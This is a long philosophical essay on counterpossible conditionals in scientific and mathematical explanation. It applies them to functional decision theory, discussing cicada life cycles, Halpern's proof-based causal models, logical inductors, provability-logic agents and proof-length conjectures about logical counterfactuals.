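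Jenny's formal model has the same feature. Each of its "worlds" is a collection of problems that are solvable there. If a problem is in the collection, so is every problem reducible to it, and the actual world is the smallest collection. The smallest collection that includes the validity problem also includes the halting problem but not arithmetical truth, so the two claims get the truth values they appear to have. The worlds differ only in which problems are solvable, so 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in all of them, and `choose` returns "both." Reducibility also doesn't give arrows a direction, because the validity problem and the halting problem are reducible to each other.

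An agent could also use the oracle as a store from which the Newcomb program reads both the prediction and the act, instead of calling `choose`. Writing "only B" in the store gives $1,000,000, and writing "both" gives $1,000. This contradicts no theorem, because the store is an input and can hold any value, whatever `choose` returns. But someone has to decide which calls to replace. If the act comes from the store and the prediction still comes from `simulate`, box B stays empty, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only B.

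## Changing a mathematical fact in scientific explanation

Philosophers of science have drawn graphs with arrows from facts about numbers to physical events. They want to explain events rather than choose acts, but they face the same problem as an FDT agent who sets the output of her function. Both have to suppose that a mathematical fact is different and then work out what else would change.

A standard example comes from the philosopher Alan Baker. Some North American cicadas have a 13-year life cycle and others a 17-year one. Baker's explanation, published in 2005, combines biology with arithmetic. Ecological conditions limit the cycle to between 12 and 18 years, and the cicadas do best if they seldom emerge at the same time as periodic predators. If a predator with a two-year cycle once coincides with a 14-year cicada, it will be there every time the cicada emerges, because 2 is a factor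 of 14, but it will meet a 13-year cicada only every 26 years. The only primes between 12 and 18 are 13 and 17, so natural selection favoured those cycles.

Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, try to fit this explanation into a popular theory of causal explanation. According to that theory, Suzy's throwing a rock explains why a bottle broke because the bottle would not have broken if she hadn't thrown it. Similarly, the primeness of 13 would help to explain the cicadas' 13-year cycles if the cicadas would not have had those cycles had 13 not been prime. Baron and colleagues assume that this counterpossible is true and that some others like it are false.

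### Hold fixed, vary, trace

To evaluate the conditional about Suzy, people hold some facts fixed, such as everything that happened until just before the throw. They then vary the throw and trace the consequences through whatever they have not held fixed. Baron and colleagues propose to evaluate conditionals about numbers in the same way.

One objection, which Williamson had raised in a similar form, is that changing one sum would make all numbers equal. Suppose 5 + 7 were 13. Since 5 + 7 is 12, 12 would be 13, and subtracting 12 from both sides gives 0 = 1. Any two numbers m and n give the same result when multiplied by 0, so they would also give the same result when multiplied by 1, and m would equal n.

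Baron and colleagues reply that this argument holds too much fixed. They compare it to an argument about John, who wore a green jacket to a photo shoot: if he had worn a blue one, blue would be green, because the jacket he wore was green. Nobody accepts that conclusion, because anyone who supposes that John wore a blue jacket stops supposing that he wore the green one. Likewise, anyone who supposes that 5 + 7 is 13 should stop supposing that it is 12.

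They concede that the two cases may differ. If John had worn the blue jacket, the green one would have been somewhere else, but it is unclear which part of arithmetic would no longer hold. It could be the old sum, the rule for subtraction, or the rule that every number times 0 gives the same result. They think this means at most that there are more or harder decisions to make.

They also reject the suggestion that someone who supposes 17 to be composite is only imagining a different use of the word "seventeen." Kocurek's proposal for counterpossibles is close to this suggestion. They give the example of mathematicians in 2017, who could ask what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis was true and what would follow if it was false, without knowing which supposition was impossible. It is hard to believe that the mathematicians were asking about the hypothesis in one case and about the meanings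 of words in the other.

### Keeping the change small

Baron and colleagues decide what to hold fixed by working backwards from the supposition. They change the mathematical fact while holding some of arithmetic fixed, and if this produces a contradiction, they hold less fixed. They stop at the largest part of arithmetic that they can keep without contradiction. If there are several such parts, they choose one according to their interests, which the context determines.

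To give 13 the factors 2 and 6, they replace multiplication with multiplication*, which is the same except that 2 times 6 is 13 instead of 12. To link numbers to insects, they hold fixed the mapping between whole numbers and lengths of time in years. Thirteen years then divides into six two-year periods, so a predator with a two-year cycle appears whenever a 13-year cicada does, and the cicadas do not evolve a 13-year cycle.

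Taken literally, this describes a strange world in which the multiples of 2 are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13 and 14, so the predator waits three years before appearing in year 13 and one year before appearing in year 14.

Numbers map to many things besides cicadas. If changing multiplication made squares behave like cubes, gravity might weaken with the cube of distance instead of the square, and then there would be no galaxies and no cicadas. Baron and colleagues stop the change from spreading by holding fixed only the mapping from numbers to the cicadas' life cycles and letting all other mappings break. They allow contradictions to remain in arithmetic as long as they do not bear on the cicadas. They compare this to pushing a lump in a carpet away from the part of the floor one cares about.

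Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, replies that the contradictions arise too close to the changed fact to be pushed away. Under multiplication*, 2 × 3 is still 6 and 2 × 6 is 13, so 2 × (2 × 3) is 13. But 2 × 2 is still 4 and 4 × 3 is 12, so (2 × 2) × 3 is 12. The same three numbers therefore multiply to both 12 and 13, and the theorem that every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation also fails.

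Multiplication* is not in itself contradictory. It is a function with one value for each pair of numbers, and a contradiction arises only if one also keeps the rule that the grouping of factors makes no difference. Baron and colleagues can drop that rule, but losing a basic law is a large disruption, and they had said that multiplication* preserves the theorems of ordinary multiplication except where changing the factors of 13 requires otherwise. *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* makes the related point that once the structure has changed this much, the conditional is no longer about the natural numbers.

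Kasirzadeh also questions whether the primeness of 13 makes the difference. The first three rows of this table are test cases from Baron and colleagues, and the last is Kasirzadeh's.

| Supposition | Effect on the cicadas | Would they still have 13-year cycles? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 also has the factors 2 and 6 | 13-year cicadas meet two-year and six-year predators | No |
| 12 also has the factors 5 and 7 | A 12-year cycle becomes even worse | Yes |
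| 13 also has the factors 19 and 23 | None, because no predator has such a long cycle | Yes |
| 13 has only the factor 1 | 13-year cicadas meet even fewer predators | Yes |

In the last row, 13 is not prime, since a prime has exactly two factors, yet the cicadas keep their cycle. Whether they would have had a different cycle "if 13 had not been prime" therefore depends on how 13 fails to be prime. Kasirzadeh adds that the last supposition arguably changes less about 13 than the first, because it removes one factor instead of adding two.

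In the third row, the answer depends on the ecological limit of 18 years. Kasirzadeh asks why that limit should still hold in a world where 13 years can be divided into periods of 23 years. An organism that can live for 13 years there might also be able to live for 23. Baron and colleagues could reply that they hold the limit fixed, but this is a further decision that does not follow from tracing the change in arithmetic.

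### Arrows from numbers to insects and honeycombs

Baron and colleagues next draw a graph with twenty variables, each a statement that is either true (1) or false (0). Some statements are about animals, such as "there is a cicada predator with a two-year cycle," and others are about numbers, such as "13 is prime." A statement with parents takes the lowest of their values, so it is true only if all of them are. The last variable is "cicadas will evolve life cycles of 13 and 17."

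Setting the statement about the two-year predator to false makes the last variable false. Without that predator, the cicadas might have evolved a 14-year cycle, provided there was no seven-year predator either. Setting "13 and 17 are each coprime with both 2 and 3" to false also makes the last variable false. Two numbers are coprime if they have no common factor above 1. Baron and colleagues emphasise that both changes work the same way in the graph, although one is to a biological statement and the other to an arithmetical one.

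But the second change leaves a contradiction in the graph. The statement about coprime numbers has three parents: that 13 is prime, that 17 is prime, and that a prime is coprime with every other number. Pearl's recipe cuts the arrows from these parents and leaves them all true, so 13 and 17 are still prime and primes are still coprime with 2 and 3, yet 13 or 17 is not. Baron and colleagues would have given up one of the parents in their verbal procedure. The graph gives an answer only because each statement in it is just a 1 or a 0, with no test of whether the statements are consistent.

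Their second case is the honeycomb. Bees build hexagonal cells because natural selection favours storing the most honey with the least wax, and because hexagons divide a surface into equal areas with the least total perimeter. The graph has one variable for the biological fact and one for the geometrical fact, with arrows from both to the hexagonal cells. If circles had been more efficient than hexagons, the geometrical variable would be 0 and the bees would not have evolved to build hexagons.

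Bees and cicadas can also share a variable. In both cases, natural selection makes one quantity as large or as small as possible within a limit. A farmer who wants to enclose the largest rectangular paddock with a length c of fencing has the same kind of problem, and the solution is a square with sides of c/4. Lagrange multipliers are a general method for solving such problems. Baron and colleagues suggest that changing the mathematics behind this method, which they call a "master handle," would change the honeycombs and the life cycles together.

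Like the output of a decision function in Fiona's graph, this variable in their graph is one mathematical fact with arrows to two physical systems that do not affect each other. But the biologist already has an independent account of each system. She can study how bees use wax and how often cicadas meet predators, and she uses the mathematics to connect her findings. *Mathematics and Explanatory Generality* (2019) goes further and argues that mathematics contributes generality to such explanations only by making physical dependencies easier for people to grasp. On that view, the arrows from mathematics are a convenience, because all the real dependencies are physical.

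### Equations as steps in a proof

FDT may also need arrows between mathematical facts, for example from the output of one program to the output of another. In *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2020) extended their theory to explanations of one mathematical fact by another. For example, the product of three consecutive positive whole numbers is always divisible by 6 because at least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. Baron and his colleagues ask whether the product would still be divisible by 6 if none of the three had to be even.

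Kasirzadeh describes their method as holding fixed the facts upstream of the supposition, on which the supposed fact depends, and letting the facts downstream change. For example, suppose that none of 503, 504 and 505 is even. The product of two numbers is even only if at least one of them is, so 503 × 504 would not be even, and neither would 503 × 504 × 505. The latter would therefore not be divisible by 6.

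Kasirzadeh objects that 504 = 252 × 2 is plausibly an upstream fact. If it stays true and we suppose that 504 is not even, then 252 × 2 is not even, so 2 is not divisible by 2. Kasirzadeh also complains that the supposition leads to this conclusion too directly to leave any consequences to trace. This seems overstated, since the argument passes through a rule about even products. The first objection is harder to answer. Holding upstream facts fixed requires already knowing which mathematical facts are upstream, and an FDT agent wants a graph because she does not know this.

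In *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, Halpern (2025) builds graphs whose structural equations encode the steps of a proof. He starts from a theory of explanation he developed with Pearl, in which an explanation must tell someone something she did not know. If she already knew that a man had worked with asbestos for years, that fact would not explain his lung cancer to her. Mathematical facts hold in every possible world, so an agent who considers only possible worlds already knows them all, and under this theory none can explain anything to her. Halpern therefore lets her also consider impossible worlds.

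His main example is the question of why 4373 is the sum of two squares. One answer is the calculation 62² + 23² = 3844 + 529 = 4373. Another uses Fermat's theorem that an odd prime is the sum of two squares exactly when it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The number 4373 is prime and leaves a remainder of 1.

Halpern's agent knows the theorem and the remainder but not whether 4373 is prime. She is also unsure whether 4373 would be a sum of two squares if it were not prime, because some non-prime numbers with a remainder of 1 are, such as 25 (9 + 16), and others, such as 33, are not. So she considers two causal models. In one, 4373 would not be a sum of two squares if it were not prime, and in the other it still would be.

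To count as an explanation, a set of facts must meet two main requirements. Setting those facts to true must make 4373 a sum of two squares in every situation the agent considers possible. And wherever the facts and the conclusion both hold, at least one of the facts must be a cause of the conclusion or part of a cause. "It is prime and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4" meets both requirements. The theorem guarantees the first. To show the second, Halpern keeps 4373 prime but sets the remainder to something other than 1, and 4373 is then no longer a sum of two squares. He can change the remainder in the agent's model even though the agent is certain of it, just as Fiona can set an output that she knows her function will not give.

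Halpern thinks that the calculation is a worse explanation than the one from Fermat's theorem. If 62² + 23² had a different value, 4373 would still be the sum of two other squares, provided it was prime and had a remainder of 1. The calculation makes the difference by itself only if 4373 is not prime and the first causal model is right. One of Halpern's measures of an explanation's quality is the probability that it meets the requirements. Suppose the agent thinks that 4373 is prime with probability 0.2, gives each causal model a probability of 0.5, and treats these questions and the calculation as independent. Then the calculation meets the second requirement with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, while the explanation from Fermat's theorem meets it with probability 1.

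This verdict does not seem to follow from Halpern's definition, which also accepts parts of joint causes as explanations. When lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough to start a forest fire, he counts the lightning as an explanation because the lightning and the match together caused the fire. The calculation and the remainder are also a joint cause, since if both had been different and 4373 were still prime, it would not have been a sum of two squares. By the same standard, the calculation appears to be a full explanation.

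Halpern keeps changes from spreading by limiting which variables his model includes. It has no variable for the factors that 4373 would have if it were not prime, so he does not have to say what they would be. An FDT agent could do the same, with one variable for her function's output, one for her act and one for the prediction. She would avoid most of the contradictions, but somebody would still have to write the equation for the prediction.

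### Which fact explains which

The height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun explain the length of its shadow. Someone can also calculate the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow does not explain the height. Interventions account for the difference, because making the pole taller would lengthen the shadow, while altering the shadow by shining a lamp on it would not change the pole. In *Asymmetries as a Challenge to Counterfactual Accounts of Non-Causal Explanation*, Lange (2019) argues that several theories of non-causal explanation lack a substitute for this test. In non-causal cases, two facts may each depend counterfactually on the other even though only one explains the other.

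*Challenges Facing Counterfactual Accounts of Explanation in Mathematics* (Lange 2021) makes the same criticism of theories about proofs. Lange grants for the sake of argument that countermathematicals can be true or false in an interesting way, but argues that these theories still miss the direction of explanation and make explaining too easy. One of his examples, which Halpern discusses, is the fact that 123321 is divisible by 37. One could "explain" this by noting that 123284 is divisible by 37 and that adding 37 preserves divisibility by 37. One could equally start from 123358 and subtract 37.

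Halpern answers that a fact can explain something to an agent only if it is among the concepts she has in mind, and that some explanations are better than others. If she had just been discussing 123284, he would accept that number as part of an explanation. This deals with the excess of explanations but doesn't determine which of two facts explains the other. In another of his examples, a polynomial f has the value 0 at x = 2 because x − 2 is a factor of f. His agent knows that each of these facts holds exactly when the other does, so an equation that made the factor depend on the value would fit her knowledge equally well.

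Gijsbers (2017), in *A Quasi-Interventionist Theory of Mathematical Explanation*, proposes a source for the direction of explanation. A mathematical object could not have had different properties, so he suggests choosing a different object instead of changing the properties of one. To find the sum 1 + 2 + … + n, for example, one can write the numbers forwards, write them backwards underneath, and add each pair. There are n pairs and each adds up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n + 1). The same method works for the odd numbers 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1), where each pair adds up to 2n and the sum is therefore n². The method explains the first result because it shows how the result changes when someone picks another series, and this doesn't require supposing anything impossible.

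For the direction, Gijsbers introduces *quasi-interventions*. One keeps the definitions fixed, swaps one object for another, and sees what changes in the things that mathematicians have defined from it. He illustrates this with two sequences:

- S is 1, 5, 28, 3, 2, 47, 3.
- T is 1, 6, 34, 37, 39, 86, 89.

If a mathematician starts with the sequence S and defines T as its running totals, then T always increases because every number in S is positive. If she starts with T and defines S as T's first number followed by the differences between neighbours, then every number in S is positive because T starts with a positive number and always increases. The sequences are the same in both cases, so the direction of explanation comes from her choice of definitions.

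Gijsbers accepts that the direction is subjective in this sense, and argues that causal explanation can be subjective too. People often heat pressure cookers and seldom hit them with hammers, so they explain the pressure in a cooker by its temperature and not by its volume, although hitting it would also raise the pressure. In *Facing asymmetry*, Ina Jäntgen (2021) also works towards a quasi-interventionist theory, meant to cover both causal and non-causal explanations.

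A quasi-intervention on Fiona's decision function would replace it with another function, like the edit to `choose` in the Newcomb program. As in that program, the prediction would change only if its definition mentions her function. Definitions therefore provide a direction of dependence, but this direction distinguishes between programs that compute the same thing, which FDT is supposed to treat alike.

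Baron (2020), in *Counterfactual Scheming*, tries to distinguish explanatory conditionals from others by their generality, counting a conditional as explanatory if it fits a pattern that also covers cases governed by different laws of nature. Suppose an engine has small gears with 2 to 9 teeth and large gears with 12 to 18. The small gears wear out most slowly if the large ones have 13 or 17 teeth, for the same arithmetical reason that the cicadas have their cycles.

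In *A Scheme Foiled*, Povich objects that the flagpole fits such a pattern too. A 12.59-foot pole casts a 15-foot shadow when the sun is at 40 degrees, and a painter's triangular canvas can have the same measurements, although different laws govern shadows and canvases. He also argues that Baron's theory does not secure the direction of explanation. Terry cannot untie his knot because it is a trefoil, which nobody can undo without cutting the string. If he had untied it, it would follow that the knot was not a trefoil, but his success would not explain why it wasn't one.

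### Strawberries and a fallen tree

Dickson (2021) argues in *Mathematical Causation* that some mathematical facts are causes in the ordinary sense. In an example of Lange's, a mother cannot divide 23 whole strawberries equally among three children, because 23 is not divisible by 3. Dickson compares this to a river that can flow down either of two channels until a tree falls across one. The tree causes the water to take the other channel by making the first unavailable, just as the indivisibility of 23 by 3 makes an equal division unavailable.

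Dickson gives both cases the same graph and the same structural equations. If the tree had not fallen, the water would have taken the first channel, and if 23 had been divisible by 3, the mother would have shared the strawberries equally. Because the same changes to the variables have the same results in both cases, Dickson concludes that both relations are causal.

But the river's graph has support that the strawberries' graph lacks, because, as Dickson notes, someone could build a scale model of the river and remove the tree, whereas nobody can build a model in which 23 is divisible by 3. Dickson's own way of determining direction also causes difficulty. Dickson says that the set whose only member is Socrates depends on Socrates, and not the reverse, because the only way to remove the set is to remove Socrates. If an arrow requires some conceivable way of changing the thing it starts from,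 then no arrows should lead out of arithmetic.

Dickson answers that counterpossibles can replace ordinary counterfactuals here, and that it is no special problem if a change in arithmetic would have widespread consequences. Following Lange, Dickson points out that people use conditionals beginning "if Julius Caesar had been alive today", even though this supposition also requires many other changes, such as time travel or a much later birth. This is a fair reply to someone who rejects every supposition with unclear consequences, but it does not help to determine which consequences would follow.

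One of Dickson's examples shows how much this matters for FDT. Dickson considers it clearly true that a calculator could have divided 23 by 3 without a remainder if arithmetic had allowed it. In a footnote, Dickson suggests adding "and had mathematicians known this fact" to the supposition. The calculator might then give a different answer because its designers believed something different. If arithmetic affects the answer through the designers' beliefs, a calculator they had already built would not change, and neither would a prediction already made.

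*Explanatory abstractions* (2016) also discusses the strawberries, and expresses doubt that numbers depend on one another in anything like the way effects depend on causes. The mother's failure can be explained without such a dependence, because she could have had 24 strawberries and would then have succeeded.

### What an explainer can leave to context

Kasirzadeh's last objection is that nobody learns anything from changing a mathematical fact. Someone who wonders what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown the rock can run a simulation, or imagine different situations and learn to predict and control what happens to bottles, but supposing that 13 is composite allows none of this. Kasirzadeh also suspects that Baron and colleagues chose multiplication* because it gave the answer they expected, and that another operation would have given the opposite answer.

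Baron and colleagues openly assume that the conditionals about the cicadas are true, and ask what one would have to hold fixed for them to be true. As for why anyone should hold those things fixed, they write, "we pass the buck." This is a reasonable way to study explanation, because people agree that the primeness of 13 helps to explain the cicadas, so a philosopher can reject any way of changing arithmetic that implies otherwise.

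Newcomb's problem has no agreed answer from which Fiona could work out what to hold fixed. Suppose she applies the same procedure to the output of her decision function. One mapping connects the function to what she does, and another connects it to what the predictor calculated. She takes both boxes, as Carl does, if she holds only the first mapping fixed, but takes only box B if she holds both fixed. Baron and colleagues would have her hold fixed the mappings directly related to her supposition, but proponents of CDT and FDT disagree about whether the predictor's mapping is one of these.

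Their advice about the physical world does not settle the matter either. They typically hold fixed the laws of nature and the past up to some point. For the cicadas, that point must come before the life cycles evolved, or the change in arithmetic would come too late to affect them. Fiona could put it before or after the prediction. The cicada case gives some support for the earlier point, since it shows that a change to a timeless fact can affect the past. But in that case the explainer chose the point to suit an event she already wanted to explain.

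Fiona also can't let her interests decide which mappings to keep, as Baron and colleagues do when several ways of changing arithmetic are equally conservative. She wants as much money as possible whichever mappings she keeps. If she kept whichever mappings made one of her options look most profitable, she would also keep a mapping from her choice to her eye colour, and would take only B when the predictor looks only at her eyes.

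Halpern considers it a strength of his theory that explanations depend on what the listener knows and which concepts she uses. Two teachers can explain 4373 differently to two pupils without either being wrong. But if two advisers gave Fiona different mappings to hold fixed, one could tell her to take only B and the other to take both. A theory of choice would have to determine which advice she should follow.

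## Using the order of derivation to direct the arrows

Two advisers who disagree about what Fiona should hold fixed may still agree about the order in which facts can be worked out. A calculator that adds 6288 and 1048 digit by digit has to compute 8 + 8 before it can compute the total. Some decision theorists therefore treat one logical fact as upstream of another if a reasoning process settles it first, and they call this ordering *logical time*. It could give a direction even to the arrow between equivalent statements, because a reasoner who derives one from the other reaches one of them first.

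### Simulating someone as a way of seeing the past

A chess player considers moving her bishop, imagines how the game would continue and sees that she would lose, so she leaves the bishop where it is. The real game depends on the imagined one, so the imagined one comes earlier in logical time, even though it was never played on a board.

Computing budgets give a similar order. Suppose one program runs for 100 steps and another for 10,000. The longer program can run the shorter one to the end and respond to its output. It can observe that output but not affect it, much as people can observe but not affect the past. The shorter program has too few steps to run the longer one to the end.

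Being later in the order of derivation can be a disadvantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who simulates her opponent and finds that he will go straight has to swerve, so she would have done better as the one he simulated. If each driver tries to simulate the other in full, neither simulation finishes. MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021) describes time as causality and aims to save the concept from the causal loops that decision problems create.

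Logical time also makes a single game resemble a series. Before playing a prisoner's dilemma, an agent can work out what she and her opponent would do with less time to think, and treat those smaller games as earlier rounds. She could then play tit-for-tat, copying what her opponent did in the previous round. Suppose both players do this, and call each amount of thinking time a level. If both cooperate or both defect at level 0, they do the same at every later level. If only one cooperates at level 0, they swap roles at each level, so at every level one gets 3 and the other gets 0. Repeated games are known to have many stable outcomes, some of them bad.

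The agent also needs a reason to play tit-for-tat. Suppose the real game takes place at level 50. Her opponent responds to what she does at level 49, so her act at level 50 cannot influence him, and she gains 1 by defecting. She should cooperate only if her outputs at levels 49 and 50 change together. Like Fiona's weekly decisions about the gym, those outputs come from different inputs, and the order of the levels does not connect them.

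### The days of a logical inductor

Logical time is an informal idea, but Garrabrant and colleagues devised an algorithm, called a *logical inductor*, that runs in numbered days. It works like a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price on a given day is the sentence's probability on that day. As the days pass, a slow theorem-prover releases proofs. Roughly, the prices must be set so that no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

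Suppose the market kept overpricing wrong answers to multiplications like 123 × 456. A trader who knew that the product of two multiples of 3 is a multiple of 9 could profit repeatedly by selling shares in answers that aren't multiples of 9. The prices therefore come to follow the rule, often before the prover reaches a particular product.

A fact's date could be the day its price settles near $1 or $0. The prices on an earlier day would then represent the state before the fact was known, and *Operationalizing FDT* suggests using an inductor this way. Suppose that on day 10 Fiona's two possible outputs are each priced at 50 cents, and "her output and the prediction match" is priced at 99 cents. Conditional on either output, the prediction then matches with a probability of about 0.99. By day 1,000 the prices for her output and the prediction have all settled near $1 or $0, so they no longer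 show this connection.

On early days, a logical inductor assigns poor prices to many of the sentences an agent will later care about. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* illustrates this with an inductor that predicts a sequence of bits. By a given day, it has reasonable probabilities for an initial stretch and for some later bits that follow easy patterns, but its other probabilities may be garbage. We also can't go back and price a single new sentence on an early day, because traders can base their bets on the price of any other sentence, so all the prices have to be computed together.

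The post proposes that traders betting on a sentence may look only at the prices of sentences of the same length or shorter, on the same day or earlier. Only finitely many prices then affect any given price, so an agent can later work out what price a sentence nobody had considered would have had on day 10. The post reports further technical obstacles.

Prices conditional on an act can also be wrong if the agent never performs the act. Suppose she can take $5 or $10, and a wealthy trader bets that if she takes the $10 she will end up with nothing. She trusts the resulting price and takes the $5. The bet is conditional on her taking the $10, so it is void, and the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round.

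One remedy is for her to try each act at random on rare occasions. In Newcomb's problem, this would mislead her if the predictor could not foresee the random choices. When she took both boxes at random, the prediction would be the same as on other days, and she would get $1,000 more than by taking only B. She would learn to take both, as though someone had cut the arrow between her output and the prediction.

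### Acts defined by what someone can prove

Vladimir Slepnev derives the direction of the arrows from provability in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. His method uses provability logic, which extends ordinary logic with the symbol □, read as "Peano arithmetic proves that." *A primer on provability logic* endorses his proposal to restate Dai's updateless theory in this way.

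Let A be the sentence "the agent acts" and O the sentence "the good outcome happens." Slepnev defines the agent by

A ↔ □(A → O).

She acts exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that the good outcome happens if she acts. The sentence A appears on both sides, but on the right it appears only inside the □, and this guarantees that some sentence fits the definition. Logicians call such a sentence a *fixed point*. O may also depend on A, and Slepnev works out four cases:

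| How O depends on A | Does she act? | Does O happen? |
|---|---|---|
| O is always true | Yes | Yes |
| O is always false | No | No |
| O is true exactly when she acts | Yes | Yes |
| O is true exactly when she does not act | No | Yes |

In the last case, "if she acts, O happens" amounts to "she does not act." She therefore acts if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that she doesn't, which would make the proven statement false. Assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, there is no such proof, so she does not act and O happens. O is true in every case except the one where it is false by definition.

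When there are several acts and outcomes, the agent collects every provable sentence of the form "if I do this, that happens" and performs the act with the best outcome. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, she can prove that taking only box B yields $1,000,000 and that taking both boxes yields $1,000, so she takes only box B. She doesn't have to find copies of herself first, because any program that provably matches hers counts as a copy, regardless of who wrote it or when it ran.

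If she doesn't perform an act, then any statement that performing it implies some outcome is true, whatever the outcome. She still gets the best outcome in any problem where each act provably leads to some outcome. For example, suppose Peano arithmetic proved that taking both boxes yields $5,000,000. She would then take both, and since what Peano arithmetic proves is true, she would get $5,000,000. The boxes can't hold that much, so there is no such proof. Some misleading implications can still be provable, but they are harmless. If $1,000,000 is the best outcome on her list and Peano arithmetic proves that she takes only B, it also proves that taking both yields $1,000,000.

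Slepnev's definition therefore supports good choices without determining what would have happened otherwise. One commenter declined to call it logical causality because it cannot be used to answer questions such as "What if π were 3?" Its direction comes from an asymmetry between the definitions of the act and the outcome. The outcome may depend on the act directly, while the act depends on the outcome only through what someone can prove about it. A proof that A leads to O does not show that O depends on A. In the first row of the table, she acts although O would have happened anyway, and she also acts if O is a true statement about a digit of π.

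### Shorter proofs and truer counterfactuals

Slepnev's agent needs to know whether a proof exists, however long it is. An agent with limited time has to stop searching at some point, so whether it finds a proof depends on the proof's length. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof lengths are a guide to counterfactuals. Suppose the shortest proof of "if A, then B" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if A, then not B." Then, according to the conjecture, B would have been true if A had been.

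This often gives the arrow that FDT needs. Suppose Fiona's function runs for a million steps and outputs "take both," and a 50-line proof shows that the predictor's program always matches it. We can derive a full box from the supposition that her function outputs "take only B" with a short argument. To derive an empty box from the same supposition, we would have to work through the million steps and show that the supposition is false. The conjecture doesn't give the arrow a direction in the Newcomb program where `choose` is a single instruction, because both proofs there are a few lines long.

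Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample, which *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents in simplified form. An agent can perform act 1 or act 2. Act 2 pays $5. Act 1 pays $10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and nothing if it is not. The agent performs act 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that act 1 would pay $10. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, it seems clear that she would get $10 by performing act 1. But Peano arithmetic proves that if she performs act 1, she gets nothing:

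1. Suppose she performs act 1 and gets something. Then Peano arithmetic is consistent, since otherwise act 1 would have paid nothing.
2. She performs act 1 only if her search for a proof succeeds. So Peano arithmetic proves that act 1 pays $10.
3. Peano arithmetic can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that she performs act 1 and that she gets $10.
4. She gets $10 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it is then inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

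Peano arithmetic does not prove that act 1 would pay something, so the conjecture implies that the wrong answer is correct. In fact the agent's search fails, and she takes the $5. If she limits the length of the proofs she searches for, Peano arithmetic proves both answers, but the proof of the wrong one is short and any proof of the right one is longer than her limit.

The post traces the fault to step 2, which reasons backwards from the agent's act to the search that produced it. Pearl's recipe blocks this kind of inference, but a proof can go in either direction between causes and effects, so the shortest proof doesn't have to follow the arrows.

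*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposes a repair. Let d(X) be the length of the shortest proof of X from a chosen set of axioms, which may be inconsistent. The score of X is

ν(X) = d(not X) / (d(not X) + d(X)).

A sentence scores close to 1 if it is much easier to prove than its negation. For Eisenstat's example, one adds to Peano arithmetic the axioms that Peano arithmetic is consistent and that the agent performs act 1. It then follows quickly from the rules of the game that she gets $10, while the proof that she gets nothing is longer because it has to use Gödel's theorem. If the proof that she gets $10 takes 100 lines and the proof that she doesn't takes 9,900, "she gets $10" scores 0.99.

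The scores also depend on how quickly a false supposition leads to a contradiction. If the shortest proof of a contradiction has N lines, every sentence has a proof of at most N + 1 lines, so all scores lie between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2). If 1 + 1 = 3 leads to a contradiction in 8 lines, for example, all scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Supposing that Fermat's last theorem is false allows scores closer to 0 and 1, provided every proof of a contradiction from that supposition is long. This fits the impression that one can say more about mathematics without Fermat's last theorem than about mathematics where 1 + 1 = 3.

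Eisenstat also found a counterexample to a stronger version of the repaired conjecture, and according to an update to the post, the repair fails. Let X be a statement that is hard to prove or refute, such as one about a remote digit of π. Act a pays $10 if X is true and nothing otherwise, and act b pays $5. The agent performs a only if she finds a short proof that a would pay $10. She finds none and performs b. Now suppose that she performs a, and add an axiom that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. By her rule, there must be a short proof that a pays $10, so a pays $10. This argument is just as short when X is false, in which case a would seem to pay nothing.

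One commenter at first found this conclusion reasonable, then noticed that it again relies on reasoning backwards from the act. He still preferred the conjecture to its rivals. If other programs base their choices on the same mathematical facts as the agent, she may have to reason from her own act back to those facts to work out what the programs would do. This is a difficulty for FDT, because the step that connects her to similar agents also produces the false conclusions. *Counterfactual Induction* builds the proof-length idea into a variant of logical induction, which requires a generalised notion of probability. It gives definite answers about impossible worlds, but those answers can still depend on reasoning backwards along an arrow.

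### A prediction that comes before the choice

Newcomb's problem is a natural test for logical time because the predictor reaches its answer before the agent reaches hers. Suppose the predictor fills the boxes on Monday and Fiona chooses on Friday. If the predictor simulates her, it has to work through her deliberation and calculate her output before it can reach a prediction, so the arrow runs from her function to the prediction, as FDT requires.

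A predictor that takes a shortcut is harder to accommodate. Suppose it needs only 100 steps because it has studied similar agents, while Fiona deliberates for 10,000. She has time to run the predictor's program and see its output before she chooses. If she directs the arrows in her graph by time of computation, the prediction is upstream of her choice, and her output cannot affect it. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, so she takes both. The predictor knows how such agents choose, so it leaves B empty.

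In the original version of this problem, the predictor has less computing time than the agent but stronger axioms. It can find a short proof of what she will do, and she can run it to see what it predicted. The agent comes later if they are ordered by number of steps, but the predictor comes later if they are ordered by strength of axioms. An inductor brings the two orders closer together, because with enough time it learns to trust what stronger axioms prove. However, agents who use inductors can still predict each other by looking at what similar agents do in similar problems.

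A defender of logical time could date each fact by its shortest derivation, whichever machine finds it. If a 90-step proof shows that Fiona's function outputs "take only B," this fact comes before a prediction at step 100, and the arrow runs from her output to the prediction, as FDT needs. But if she also relies on a calculation that takes at least 500 steps, her output would come before one of her reasons for it, and the graph could have an arrow from her output to that reason.

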